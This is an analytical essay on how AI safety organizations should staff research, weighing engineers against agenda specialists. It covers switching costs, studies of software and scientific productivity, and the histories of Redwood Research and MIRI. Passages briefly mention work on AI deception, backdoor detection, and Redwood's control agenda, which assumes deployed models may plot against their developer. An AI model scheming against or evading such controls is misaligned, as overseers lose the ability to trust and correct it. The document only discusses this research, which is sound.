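A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued that returns diminish. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably taken the easiest opportunities, so each new Iterator will find less. yams thought that each of the interviewees' agendas could take on more than 100 Iterators, given enough managers and money. Most interviewees had experiments waiting, which supports yams, but an employer's wish for more staff doesn't show how much the last person hired would contribute.

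### Whether the 2024 findings held up

When the second study came out, a reader who found it convincing asked whether anyone had checked the first, and worried about what would happen if the expected jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. The author replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed the 2024 report, but that the archetypes still seemed sound, though the emphasis was shifting. According to the author, companies wanted Iterators for now but were beginning to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. The author thought the predictions would prove "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years.

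The first study offered little to check. yams and colleagues said their priorities held only for that moment, because interviewees' predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. Demand for Iterators has continued, so one finding lasted about 18 months. The growing interest in Connectors could be a real change, but Teichman talked to different people, and neither study counted answers in a way that allows comparison. The forecast about Connectors covers the period to late 2027, so it is too early to say that it failed.

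### Data that would settle the question

Organizations could use their own project records to find out whether execution or direction is scarce. For each proposed experiment, a team could note when someone suggested it, when work began, and whether it had been waiting for an engineer, a supervisor, computing power or a decision that it was worth doing. Researchers from outside the team could then rate the proposals without knowing which ones the team had chosen. If the waiting experiments rated nearly as high as those the team ran, and most were waiting for an engineer, execution would be scarce. If engineers were free but the remaining proposals rated poorly, the team would need better direction.

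Hiring records would help too, especially how long each kind of vacancy stayed open and how much the employer had to raise the pay. For example, Anthropic's published salary range for interpretability scientists rose above the range for engineers in 2026. Scientists may have become harder to find, or Anthropic may have wanted more senior ones.

Finding out what each kind of hire contributes would be harder. Simply comparing teams that hired engineers with teams that hired research leads would be misleading, because each team presumably hired for what it thought it lacked. A funder could avoid this problem by finding similar teams that would accept either kind of hire and choosing at random which kind to fund for each team. This would still leave out Connectors who don't fit into an existing team. For them, the funder could randomly choose which proposals for new agendas to fund from those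 it had nearly accepted, then check five years later whether anyone else had taken up the work.

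## What is gained and lost when researchers change projects

An organization that is short of engineers on one project can hire more or move someone from a less important project. Supporters of hiring generalists rely on the second option. But people who move leave behind what they know about the old project, take time to become useful on the new one, and need help from colleagues who have their own work to do. Staff who can work on any project are very useful if moving them causes little disruption. Otherwise, it may be better to keep people where they are and hire for each project separately.

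### FAR.AI's portfolio of projects

FAR.AI contrasts itself with safety labs that bet on a single research direction. It does initial investigations in several areas, then develops the most promising ones through in-house research, events and grants. Once it has solved the core problems in an area, it builds a prototype to show AI companies and governments that the idea works. When it advertised for a *Head of Engineering (Research)*, its areas were deception by AI systems, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, robustness, and explainability.

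Under this plan, staff need a new project whether their investigation finds nothing and ends early or produces a working prototype and eventually leaves little research to do. FAR.AI can avoid some of these moves by giving a grant to an outside researcher who already knows the subject.

FAR.AI divides its researchers into groups called pods, each with its own lead, and has a separate pod for engineering. The new head was expected to expand the organization from three research pods to five, and from 15 technical staff to 30, within 12 to 18 months. FAR.AI hoped to hire someone who had already managed "pivots" at a start-up, a growing team or a research organization. It has also told applicants for engineering jobs that they can contribute to different agendas over time.

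If the four pods were about equal in size, each had about four people, and the end of one pod's project could have left a quarter of the technical staff without work. The advertisement doesn't cover what would happen to them. The pod could take up a new subject, which would preserve its working habits and perhaps some of its code, but it might have nobody who knows the subject. FAR.AI could instead divide the members among other pods, where they would learn from people who know the subject but would have to get used to new colleagues. Either option is easier in an organization that is doubling in size, because it has new positions to fill.

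### Embedded engineers and a shared pool

Before it changed its name, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised two arrangements for research engineers. They could be embedded in one or more research teams, or join a cross-cutting group within the Platform Team, which built infrastructure for everyone. Either way, an engineer worked mainly on one of five workstreams, such as cyber misuse or societal impacts, and sometimes did work that crossed into others.

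Both arrangements seem to have survived at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 it advertised for engineers to join its Model Transparency team. Another advertisement was for engineers who would work for the whole Research Unit and help strengthen engineering across it. A Core Technology Team now looks after the shared tools. AISI's *Software Engineer* advertisement lists among them Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for testing AI models, and a platform that hosts open models for experiments. An engineer on that team might also help one research team design its own infrastructure. Engineers who work among researchers keep a link to the Core Technology Team, since AISI has asked at least one of them to share tools with it and avoid duplicating its work.

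When an experiment fails, an embedded engineer can start on the team's next question with the same colleagues and much of the same code. Being tied to one team becomes a problem if the team closes or its next question needs little engineering. The failure of one experiment has little effect on an engineer who maintains a shared tool such as Inspect, because many other experiments rely on the tool. But that engineer is less likely to know what a particular experiment is for, and two teams may want help in the same week.

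One argument for a shared pool of engineers is that an organization may need fewer of them. Suppose each of four research teams needs a full-time engineer in half of all months, at random and independently of the others. If every team has its own engineer, the organization employs four, and each has engineering work half the time. A pool of three would be too small only when all four teams needed an engineer in the same month, which would happen in one month out of 16 on average, so the organization could save a salary.

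This assumes that engineers are useful as soon as they arrive. If they spend the first quarter of each month catching up, which embedded engineers wouldn't have to do, three engineers do only 2.25 months of work between them. The pool then falls short whenever three or four teams need help, which happens in five months out of 16.

Research on corporate software maintenance suggests that this problem is worst for complicated systems. In *How Should Companies Best Staff the Teams That Perform Software Maintenance* (2023), from Syracuse University's Whitman School, the researcher Benaroch warns that staffing teams with whoever is available starts to hurt companies "when things are very complex". A pool should therefore work best if all the teams use the same few tools and the engineers know them well.

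There is little published information about how often people move. FAR.AI and AISI describe in their advertisements what applicants might do, but they don't give the number of people who changed teams in a year or how long those people took to become productive. In the older advertisement, AISI wanted engineers who could stay for at least 12 months. Someone who stays for 12 months and changes teams halfway through has six months to make up for the productivity lost in the move.

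### When a move pays

An invented example can show how large that loss is. Suppose an engineer produces value $v$ per month on the current project and would produce $w$ per month on a new one at full strength. The engineer has $H$ months left before they leave or the work stops mattering. Onboarding takes $c$ months, during which they produce nothing. After that, they produce a fraction $p$ less than $w$ each month, perhaps because they never learn the new subject as well as the old one.

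Staying produces $vH$, and moving produces $w(H-c)(1-p)$. A move therefore pays only if

$$\frac{w}{v} \ge \frac{H}{(H-c)(1-p)}$$

With two months of onboarding, a lasting loss of 10% and 12 months left, the threshold is 12/(10 × 0.9), or 1.33, so the new project has to be worth at least a third more per month of full work than the current one. With six months left, it has to be worth at least two-thirds more. The table gives the threshold for other cases with the same lasting loss.

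| Months left | 4 months of onboarding | 2 months | 1 month | Half a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 24 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.13 |

Halving the onboarding time has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the time left, because only the ratio of the two matters. Coding agents might shorten onboarding, which would help most when little time is left. But shorter onboarding can't bring the threshold below 1.11, because the lasting loss remains. With two months of onboarding, the lasting loss exceeds the time spent onboarding once the engineer has more than 20 months left.

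Changing projects can also bring a lasting gain. An engineer who has spent a year on the wrong kind of problem may be 10% more productive after the move, which would lower the 12-month threshold to 1.09. An organization that knows what its people are good at can look for such moves.

If continuing the old project would produce nothing useful, $v$ is zero and any useful project is better than staying. The engineer then has to choose between new projects. Suppose they could join a similar project after half a month with no lasting loss of productivity, or one in a different agenda after two months with a lasting loss of 10%. Over 12 months, the first option gives 11.5 months of full work and the second gives the equivalent of nine, so the more distant project has to be worth at least 28% more per month. This may be one reason Google DeepMind's researchers stayed within interpretability when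 they turned away from sparse autoencoders.

Researchers who rotate on a fixed schedule have to settle in again with each new project. If everyone changes projects every six months and needs two months to settle in, the organization spends a third of its working time on onboarding, compared with a twelfth if they change every two years.

All this assumes that managers can compare the value of two projects. They may well be biased toward the new one, because after a year they know the current project's flaws but haven't yet found those of its replacement. If a new project looks 1.5 times as valuable and managers overrate new projects by 20%, the true ratio is 1.25. With 12 months left, a team that relied on the 1.5 estimate would switch and produce less value than if it had stayed.

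The result depends most on how long onboarding takes. If it takes six months, as yams and colleagues thought it might for an Iterator from outside AI safety, and a year is left, the new project would have to be worth 2.22 times as much as the old one. People already in the field should need less time, but nobody seems to have published a figure for moves between safety agendas, and the closest measurements come from other kinds of work.

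### Software engineers who get unfamiliar code

In *A Matter of Balance*, Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009) analyzed 5,711 maintenance tasks done by 88 people at an offshore company that maintained its clients' software. Specialization made people more productive. Some variety also helped, but too much hindered learning, and people with a balance of the two did best.

An earlier version of the analysis, in Narayanan's *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects* (2007), covered 193 engineers in 31 teams in India who fixed 12,503 bugs in one large piece of system software. Managers sometimes assigned engineers bugs in modules (parts of the software with distinct functions) that they had never worked on. Narayanan compared each engineer's average time to fix a bug in one month with the same engineer's average in other months, so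 differences in talent between engineers could not explain the results.

Engineers became slower after they received a new module, but less so if they had been at the company longer. According to Narayanan's estimates, the slowdown is proportional to $0.323 - 0.046 \ln(d)$, where $d$ is the number of days since the engineer joined. This reaches zero at about 1,120 days, or three years. The estimates appear to be for the logarithm of the time per bug. If so, after receiving a new module, someone with 79 days' experience, the least in the sample, took about 13% longer per bug, and someone with a year's experience took about 5% longer.

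These losses are small compared with the two months of no output in the invented example. But moving to a new module within the same system is a much smaller change than moving to a new research agenda. The engineers kept their tools and programming language, and a month's average could include bugs in modules they already knew. The result applies better to an engineer who moves between experiments that share a codebase than to one who moves from debate to interpretability.

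To study balance, Narayanan calculated the share $s_k$ of an engineer's bugs that came from each module $k$ and added up the squares of these shares:

$$C = \sum_k s_k^2$$

$C$ is 1 for someone who has worked on only one module, and one-eighth for someone who has split their work evenly among eight. The estimates imply that engineers were fastest when $C$ was about 0.51. For an engineer who had worked on eight modules, which was about average, that means doing roughly 70% of the work in one module and splitting the rest among the other seven. Splitting the work evenly among all eight would have made each bug take about 23% longer, again if the estimates are in logarithms. The exact optimum is uncertain because one of the two coefficients used to calculate it was only marginally significant.

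If something similar holds for research engineers, they should have a main project and do some work on others. AISI's older advertisement offered a similar arrangement, with one primary workstream and occasional work across others.

The dissertation also has evidence that newcomers slow their colleagues down. When one engineer joined a team of seven, its members took about 5% longer per bug the following month, on the same reading of the estimates. Newcomers often interrupted colleagues to ask about technical problems and how the organization worked. If six colleagues each lose 5% of a month, the team loses 0.3 months of work. Adding this to the invented example raises the 12-month threshold from 1.33 to 1.38 and the six-month threshold from 1.67 to 1.82. Formal training had no measurable effect on speed, and managers at the company thought engineers learned mostly on the job, so offering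 a course may do little to shorten onboarding.

In the dissertation, departures had no clear effect, perhaps because engineers gave notice and their teams could prepare. In the 2009 analysis, however, Narayanan and colleagues found that losing varied experience hurt a group's productivity more than losing specialized experience. The old team may therefore be hurt most by losing an engineer who has worked on a bit of everything, which is the person a manager will naturally think of moving.

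#### Sharing tasks within a team

In a preliminary draft, *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, Liu (2025) found that software teams whose members kept more strictly to their own types of task produced less. Liu studied 64,400 teams on GitHub from 2017 to 2023 and sorted their files into ten types of task, such as work on a program's user interface or its servers.

That could happen because struggling teams divide their work more sharply. Liu therefore compared similar teams that did and didn't turn on a GitHub feature that automatically distributes tasks among members. With the feature on, output rose by 21%, quality by 4%, and communication within the team by 13%, but reviewers accepted a smaller share of the submitted code.

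The two studies may be compatible, because Narayanan and colleagues measured individuals' productivity while Liu measured a whole team's output. People who work outside their specialty may write worse code at first but talk to each other more and learn how the parts of the project fit together. The lower acceptance rate is consistent with this explanation.

Liu's finding is weak evidence for moving people between agendas, because the members changed tasks but stayed on the same project. The teams also chose to adopt the feature, and some may have done so because they were about to expand. Lines of code, Liu's measure of output, can rise without any increase in useful work. The finding is a better reason for a safety team to let its scientist occasionally fix the training code and its engineer analyze some of the results.

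### Scientists who change subject

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that new papers and patents tend to have less impact the further they depart from their creators' earlier work. Scientists and inventors may lose some of their advantage in expertise, contacts and reputation when they change subject.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee reviewed the work under an earlier title. The referee praised its data and broad applicability but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The referee also suggested other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the choice to analyze journals rather than fields.

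Publication venues could be a misleading measure of how far AI safety researchers move when they change projects. Researchers on debate and on interpretability may publish at the same machine-learning conferences, so a move between the two could count as short even if the researcher has to learn a new set of problems. Conversely, a scientist who applies a familiar method to a new subject could appear to have moved a long way.

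Scientists also usually choose when to switch. Some leave because they have run out of ideas, which would make switching look worse than it is, and others because they have seen an unusually good opportunity, which would make it look better. Neither reason applies when a manager moves an engineer because a project has ended. A paper's citations are only loosely related to whether it makes an AI system safer, so a researcher who drops a popular agenda for a neglected one may lose citations but do more good.

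Some of the penalty appears before a research career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programs were at a disadvantage if they wanted to change discipline. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants recommended by someone who had published in the new discipline, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Admissions committees apparently doubted whether outsiders would fit, and a trusted colleague could reassure them. Someone who moves within an organization should face fewer such doubts, because managers already know their work.

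But the committees' doubts may have been partly justified. The pivoters they admitted were less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work. If the committees had simply been prejudiced, these pivoters would have had to be stronger than other students to get in, and should have done better. A doctorate in a new discipline is a far bigger change than a move between two safety projects, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. Still, the finding suggests that an organization shouldn't expect newcomers from another discipline to make up for a slow start with unusually original results.

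Newcomers may still notice things that insiders miss. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, describe an experiment by Abraham Luchins in which participants solved five problems with the same method and then got new problems that had a much simpler solution. None of those who went through the full set found it. When Luchins warned another group to be careful after the first problems, more than 60% found it. Specialists can get stuck on a method in the same way, and bringing in someone from another project can help. But a warning was enough for most of Luchins's second group, so a team might get much of the benefit by having an outsider review its plans for a day.

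### Specialists in fast-moving fields

Teodoridis and colleagues suggest that whether specialists or generalists do better depends on how fast a field is changing. In a slowly changing field, specialists eventually use up the good combinations of ideas within their subject, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. Specialists have the advantage when new ideas arrive all the time, because they are quicker to understand and use them.

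They tested this on theoretical mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation, and after 1989 their results suddenly became available abroad. Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. The Soviet lead was much larger in some subfields, such as integral equations, than in others. Subfields elsewhere therefore sped up by very different amounts, for reasons unrelated to the work of the mathematicians in them.

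The study followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. A specialist was someone who had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse. To identify generalists, the researchers used the shares $s_k$ of a person's papers in each subfield, much as Narayanan did for bugs:

$$D = 1 - \sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

Generalists were the 10% of people with the highest $D$, above 0.29. Someone who divides their papers evenly between two subfields scores almost exactly 0.29. Even the most varied mathematician in the sample, at 0.53, had a spread equivalent to only four or five subfields, so the comparison is between people with one subject and people with a few.

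The table shows how output changed after 1989, computed from the study's estimates. Output is the number of papers plus the number of citations they received. The changes are scaled so that the change for generalists in slower-moving subfields equals 100.

| | Slower-moving subfields | Faster-moving subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists fell behind generalists by 22% in the slower subfields and moved ahead by about 43% in the faster ones. The study's headline figure, a relative gain of 83%, combines the two changes. Most of it comes from the decline among generalists in faster subfields, since specialists there did only about 16% better than specialists in slower ones. The pattern also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain it.

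AI safety research changes quickly, which seems to favor agenda specialists. If a team moves people every year, they might all end up a little behind on everything. But part of the generalists' decline may have come from competition for colleagues. In the faster subfields, specialists' number of collaborators rose by up to 46% relative to generalists', again compared with the slower subfields. An organization can limit this effect by pairing newly arrived generalists with good specialists.

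Specialists' advantage also depends on the kind of change. The Soviet results added to what mathematicians already knew, so a specialist's knowledge became more useful. Teodoridis and colleagues caution that specialists may have no advantage when a discovery overturns the foundations of their field, and that they may resist the change. Both kinds of change occur in AI safety. A better way to train sparse autoencoders helps people who know them well, while evidence that another method works better makes some of that knowledge obsolete.

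Teodoridis and colleagues also do not settle what happens to people who specialize in tools with many uses, which describes most research engineers fairly well. A mathematician who works in four subfields has to follow the results in all four, but an engineer who specializes in training large models on many GPUs can work for four agendas while keeping up mainly with one subject, as long as someone on each project can explain the experiment's purpose.

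## What organizational histories show about research quality

An engineer who can train models for any project still needs someone to choose good projects. A team with many engineers but few experienced researchers might do careful work on questions that matter little, or build something complicated when a simple method would have worked. Two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, have written enough about their own failures for a rough check of this idea. Redwood Research grew fast from 2021 and shrank within two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recruited engineers for a new research program in 2018 and gave up most of its hopes for the program in 2020. The cases overlap, because one of Redwood's leaders had worked on MIRI's program and helped recruit for it.

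### Redwood's plan in 2021

When Redwood Research answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, it had ten staff and was hiring researchers and engineers. It planned to collect project ideas from alignment researchers elsewhere, hire people to carry them out, and provide management and operational support. It did not plan to do much theory itself, so other people would have to supply much of the direction.

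When a reader asked whether such projects needed leaders with a strong record in machine learning, Redwood thought its work didn't depend on having the top people. It compared its projects to an earlier study that used human feedback to train a model to summarize text. That kind of work took some machine-learning skill, some thought about how the task resembled aligning far more capable systems, and many practical decisions, such as how to give feedback to the people labeling the data. For its infrastructure job, Redwood would consider people who had mostly programmed as a hobby.

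Redwood also listed ways it might fail. It might run its projects badly, or be unable to hire some type of person it turned out to need. A project might fail for a reason Redwood could have known in advance. Or a project might succeed but be useless because Redwood had misunderstood the alignment problem, a possibility it considered a big risk.

In its first project, Redwood tried to stop a language model from describing injuries when it continued a story. Contractors looked for passages that fooled a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and Redwood trained the classifier on what they found. This made the classifier somewhat more robust than standard techniques did, but it was still far from perfect. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. Redwood overstated the results in its first public account and later published an apology and a more cautious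 version.

Redwood was expanding at the same time. Shlegeris and Greenblatt said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, that Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months. That would have taken it from six people in mid-2021 to 96 by mid-2023. It had about 20 by mid-2022, many of them interns or part-time, and four full-time staff in late 2023.

### The anonymous critique

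In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the same forum, after showing Redwood a draft. They put its funding at about $21 million, a third of it for an office that other organizations also used, and they found the research underwhelming for the money. Redwood had two papers at major conferences. The critics considered its best paper no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers or another by two PhD students.

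The critics blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine-learning researchers. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make classifiers robust, with little success. The critics thought that people who knew this work could have brought a new idea to the problem or dropped it sooner. They also thought Redwood had expanded its interpretability research too early, temporarily bringing in 30 to 50 junior people before it had enough mentors.

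Redwood's chief executive agreed that the rate of output was too low and blamed much of this on the organization's structure and management. An academic who had advised Redwood defended its choice of problem. The adviser argued that anyone can call an ambitious project's failure predictable afterward, and that several of the adviser's own successes had been projects people had warned against.

The same adviser thought Redwood had carried out the project poorly. It had pursued two ambitious goals at once, although it cared mainly about one. In follow-up work, it took several months to reach a decision it should have made in one or two, and it lost a few weeks to an obstacle already known in the literature. This is good evidence for part of the critique, since an adviser had little reason to exaggerate how much Redwood didn't know.

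As a hypothetical example, suppose one ambitious project in five succeeds and a success takes 12 months. On average, a team goes through four failures for each success. If the team takes six months to recognize each failure, each success requires 36 months of work in total, compared with 20 if it takes two months. An experienced researcher who picked projects no better than anyone else could therefore still be very valuable by knowing when to stop.

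#### What commenters disputed

Some of the critics' facts were wrong or incomplete. They first wrote that Redwood's main funder had given no other nonprofit lab as much, then corrected this after a reader pointed to a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. They also drew on research about image classifiers, but a machine-learning researcher said a better comparison was earlier projects in which people wrote text to fool a model. The researcher guessed that perhaps 100 papers had done this before Redwood, but still considered the approach underexplored. Someone from the Redwood project added that they had fooled a similar model from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, whereas fooling Redwood's had required special tools.

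A researcher who worked on the papers the critics had praised called their comparison somewhat unfair. The researcher also doubted that a doctorate was a good measure of experience, and rated four years at a top AI company well above a newly finished doctorate. The researcher thought ordinary machine-learning experience could even teach bad research taste for interpretability, but that Redwood should have wanted more of it for the classifier project. If that is right, a manager can't judge whether a team has the kind of experience its agenda needs by counting senior staff.

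Another reader thought the advice to hire senior researchers was hard to follow because they are among the scarcest people in the field. Redwood's papers are also only part of what it produced. The team that became METR said Redwood's training programs and other recruiting efforts had been the largest single source of its own hires.

The critics were anonymous and relied partly on private conversations and on reviewers who had seen unpublished research. Outsiders can't check those parts of the critique, but they can compare the rest with what Redwood's leaders said two years later.

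### What Redwood's leaders now regret

Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept much of the criticism of Redwood's early research. They think Redwood should have assumed that its first paper would be bad and begun with a one-month project, so that its mistakes would have wasted less time. They also regret how little effect the paper had. Redwood had built a tool that made contractors faster by showing them which words the classifier was reacting to. AI companies later used broadly similar methods to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers, but a researcher who worked on Anthropic's version said the paper had not been very influential. Redwood had chosen injuries in fan fiction as its test, which was less useful to a company than a test on real misuse would have been, though it made that choice more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

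In late 2021 Redwood assigned part of its staff to interpretability. Its leaders now think they chose it partly because it suited one leader's mathematical strengths, and that they should have run many simple experiments before trying to develop general methods. Greenblatt attributed many of the mistakes to "just generically not being very good researchers" and to poor habits for deciding what to pursue and when to give up.

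In one project, Redwood studied how a small language model decides whether the next word should be "is" or "was". Redwood split the model's calculation into a sum of terms, starting with the effect of individual words and then adding increasingly complicated interactions. The later terms needed so much computation that Redwood wrote a good deal of code to make them feasible to compute. The model turned out to rely on many small rules that nobody could summarize. Redwood's leaders think they should have tried something easier when the computation became difficult. Strong engineering may have made this mistake worse, because a team that couldn't have written the code would have had to stop.

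Weak baselines were another problem. In 2021 Redwood wrote that machine-learning researchers often claim to beat an existing technique that works just as well when used properly. Yet when it later worked on detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, it began with complicated methods and was slow to discover that simple ones did better. Redwood evidently knew of this mistake and still made it, so an interview question about baselines might not have revealed the weakness.

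Despite a shortage of senior staff, Redwood also did some good critical work in this period and noticed that a popular agenda was in trouble. It developed a test called causal scrubbing, which measures how well an explanation accounts for what a model does. Redwood applied the test to several explanations that other researchers had published, and the scores were unimpressive. These results contributed to its decision to move away from interpretability. That shift began in late 2022, more than two years before Google DeepMind's researchers published their negative results on sparse autoencoders.

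### The work on AI control

Redwood did its most influential research after it had shrunk. In 2023 its leaders spent months working out what an AI company should do if it had to deploy very capable models right away. They noticed that most of their promising answers would work even if the models were plotting against the company, and they built the control agenda around that assumption. The first paper took about four months, with two or three people working on it at a time. The code was messy, in part because the researcher who wrote much of it didn't think good infrastructure was worth the time.

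Rohin Shah later named this work as the outside research most useful to his team at Google DeepMind. Shah knew Redwood well because he and Redwood had seriously discussed his joining. His praise doesn't contradict the critics, who were assessing the period from 2021 to early 2023, before the control paper existed, and who had said that Redwood was young and might improve.

Redwood's leaders attribute the improvement to clearer assumptions, a small group that took full responsibility, and luck, since a public set of coding problems happened to suit the experiment. They don't credit a senior hire, but they think Shah, or another experienced researcher they nearly hired, would have made the larger Redwood of 2022 work much better. Greenblatt was less sure, since that other researcher knew less in 2022 than in 2025 and would have needed strong opinions on the right subjects.

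Comparing Redwood in 2022 with Redwood in late 2023 doesn't show that small teams or conceptual thinkers do better research, because too much changed at once. By late 2023, Redwood had a different agenda, far fewer people, better language models to experiment on, and leaders with two more years of practice. The remaining staff had also outlasted several rounds of departures. The comparison does count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that a group without many senior machine-learning researchers can't do important work. It is consistent with a weaker version, that such a group needs a couple of years of funding while it learns.

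Redwood's leaders hired many people before deciding what the organization wanted to do and what it wanted to be good at. The most general lesson they drew was that an organization should make those decisions first.

### MIRI's call for engineers

MIRI had a longer and more theoretical record than Redwood. It had worked for years on agent foundations, mostly with mathematicians. In 2017 it announced that it would try out some ideas in software and wanted to hire exceptional software engineers.

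In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained why MIRI had broadened its hiring. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed it could efficiently turn the work of excellent engineers from many backgrounds into research progress. Applicants needed roughly the ability of a high-end Google programmer, but no doctorate, machine-learning background or research experience. MIRI had also required an extremely close match in research taste. It relaxed this requirement somewhat because it thought it now understood the research area well enough to guide people.

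The program was very ambitious. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, and the trained network is hard to understand. MIRI wanted a foundation for AI that was as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. Engineers would build software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like formal logic.

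MIRI measured progress by whether its researchers had become less confused about concepts such as optimization. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would mostly have to judge this progress by abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them. Engineers would get clear feedback on smaller things, such as whether their code passed the programming language's automatic consistency checks. But a program can pass every check and still be useless for understanding AI, so an engineer could have had months of good feedback on the code and very little on the idea behind it.

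MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private. It expected this to make new researchers harder to attract and evaluate, and to reduce outside feedback, but thought it would let its own researchers think more freely.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019. MIRI made eight, with a ninth due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. In 2018 Soares had written that nobody behind the new directions expected the research to die soon. But in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed", meaning that its senior researchers no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

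### Whether the hires or the agenda explain the result

Soares didn't know why the program had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might have been too hard, or the theory might have been wrong. Only poor execution could be a hiring problem, and even then the managers might have been more at fault than the engineers. MIRI did not publicly blame the people it had hired.

The agenda seems the more likely explanation. Three senior researchers had come up with its main ideas before most of the engineers arrived, and it required a replacement for the method behind almost all recent progress in AI. MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly compared with how soon it thought very powerful AI might arrive, so the program could have failed for lack of time even if the theory was right.

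The failure of a program this ambitious says very little about the quality of its staff. Suppose an excellent team would have had a 10% chance of success and a badly chosen one 5%. If the two kinds of team seemed equally likely beforehand, the failure raises the probability of a badly chosen team to only 51%. On a modest project, where the chances of success might be 80% and 40%, failure would raise it to 75%. This is another argument for Redwood's one-month project, because an organization can learn more about whether it has hired well from tasks that a good team would usually complete.

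When hiring, MIRI's senior researchers thought they understood the problem well enough to direct people whose research taste differed more from their own, a judgment that looks wrong in hindsight. If their theory was flawed, more engineers could have helped only by exposing the flaw sooner. The engineers may have done so, but MIRI published too little for outsiders to tell.

The staff's later moves also bear on the claim that engineers can simply move to the next agenda. Some people who had worked on the program switched to other experiments, some tried to rescue it, and others left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. MIRI didn't say how many of them were engineers, but an engineer hired to write Haskell for an unusual theory may be less adaptable than the job title suggests.

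MIRI has no comparison group either. Its work on agent foundations continued through the same years, but with different methods, and MIRI had changed its agenda and its hiring policy together. Redwood and MIRI are also unusual in having discussed their failures publicly. An engineer-heavy team that did well, or a team of specialists that did badly, would be missing from this evidence if it didn't publicize its results.

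### How a manager would notice weak research

Within about four years, Redwood had both the problems people tend to associate with teams of engineers (weak baselines and shallow questions) and those they tend to associate with teams of specialists (narrow methods and slow execution). A manager therefore shouldn't assume that a team will avoid any of these problems because of whom it hired.

| Failure | Usually blamed on | Example at Redwood | What a manager can check |
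|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | Engineers | Complicated backdoor detectors that did worse than simple ones | Whether the team ran the simplest method first, and how long it spent improving it |
| Shallow questions | Engineers | A classifier for injuries in fan fiction | What the team, or anyone else, would do differently after each possible result |
| Narrow methods | Specialists | General interpretability methods in place of many simple experiments | What result would make the team stop using its method |
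| Slow execution | Specialists | A second control paper that took 16 or 17 months | How long the team took to get a first result, compared with its estimate |

Baselines are the easiest to check. If a team has spent 200 hours tuning its new method and two hours on the old one, a comparison between them means little. A manager can ask a colleague with no stake in the project to spend a week improving the old method, then see whether the new method still performs better.

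Shallow questions are harder to notice because a project can go well despite them. The classifier project produced working tools and a conference paper, so it would have looked successful by most measures of progress. Wentworth's worry about rewarding people for visible results applies here. Before the work starts, a manager can ask the team to write down what they will do if the experiment succeeds and what they will do if it fails. If the two answers are the same, the experiment probably isn't worth running. The team can also ask someone who might use the result whether they would actually use it.

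Lateness alone is a poor sign of who is at fault. Redwood's second control paper took about four times as long as its first, but for part of that time only one person worked on it full-time. If it averaged one full-time person, it took 16 or 17 person-months, compared with 8 to 12 for the first. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also blamed a badly prepared test environment, which they had been slow to fix, and inexperienced staff who have since become productive. A manager who considered only the delay might have replaced the researchers without fixing the environment.

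A team that is stuck can describe the obstacle to an expert outside the organization and ask whether it is a known problem. Redwood might have saved several weeks this way. The conversation can also reveal that the team is using a specialist method out of habit. An organization as private as MIRI would find this harder, but it could have asked two or three outsiders to review the program confidentially every six months. At each review, they could have said what they would expect to see by the next one if the theory was right.

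## How coding agents change the value of each hire

Redwood wrote a lot of code for its study of "is" and "was". A team today could give much of that work to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. The code would be ready sooner, but that wouldn't make the project a better choice. Either finalist, the strong engineer or the researcher who knows one agenda, could cite this as a reason to be hired.

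### Two arguments from the same premise

The argument for hiring specialists is that coding agents have made implementation cheap. A team that can pay for computing instead of an engineer's salary still has to decide which experiment to run, so judgment about what to study becomes the scarce skill. Agents therefore help a researcher who writes passable code a great deal, while making the general engineer's main skill less valuable. Latent Space, a newsletter for people who build with AI, made one of the strongest statements of this premise when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, calling it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". The newsletter had early access from OpenAI and made this judgment on launch day.

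One argument for hiring engineers is that agents write a lot of code that works at first but causes problems later. A passable programmer often misses the bad design behind those problems. A strong engineer can direct several agents at once and reject what they get wrong. Agents also help engineers learn the literature faster. An engineer who joins an interpretability team can ask an agent which uses of sparse autoencoders have failed and get a decent answer in minutes, though a specialist may have spent months collecting the same facts.

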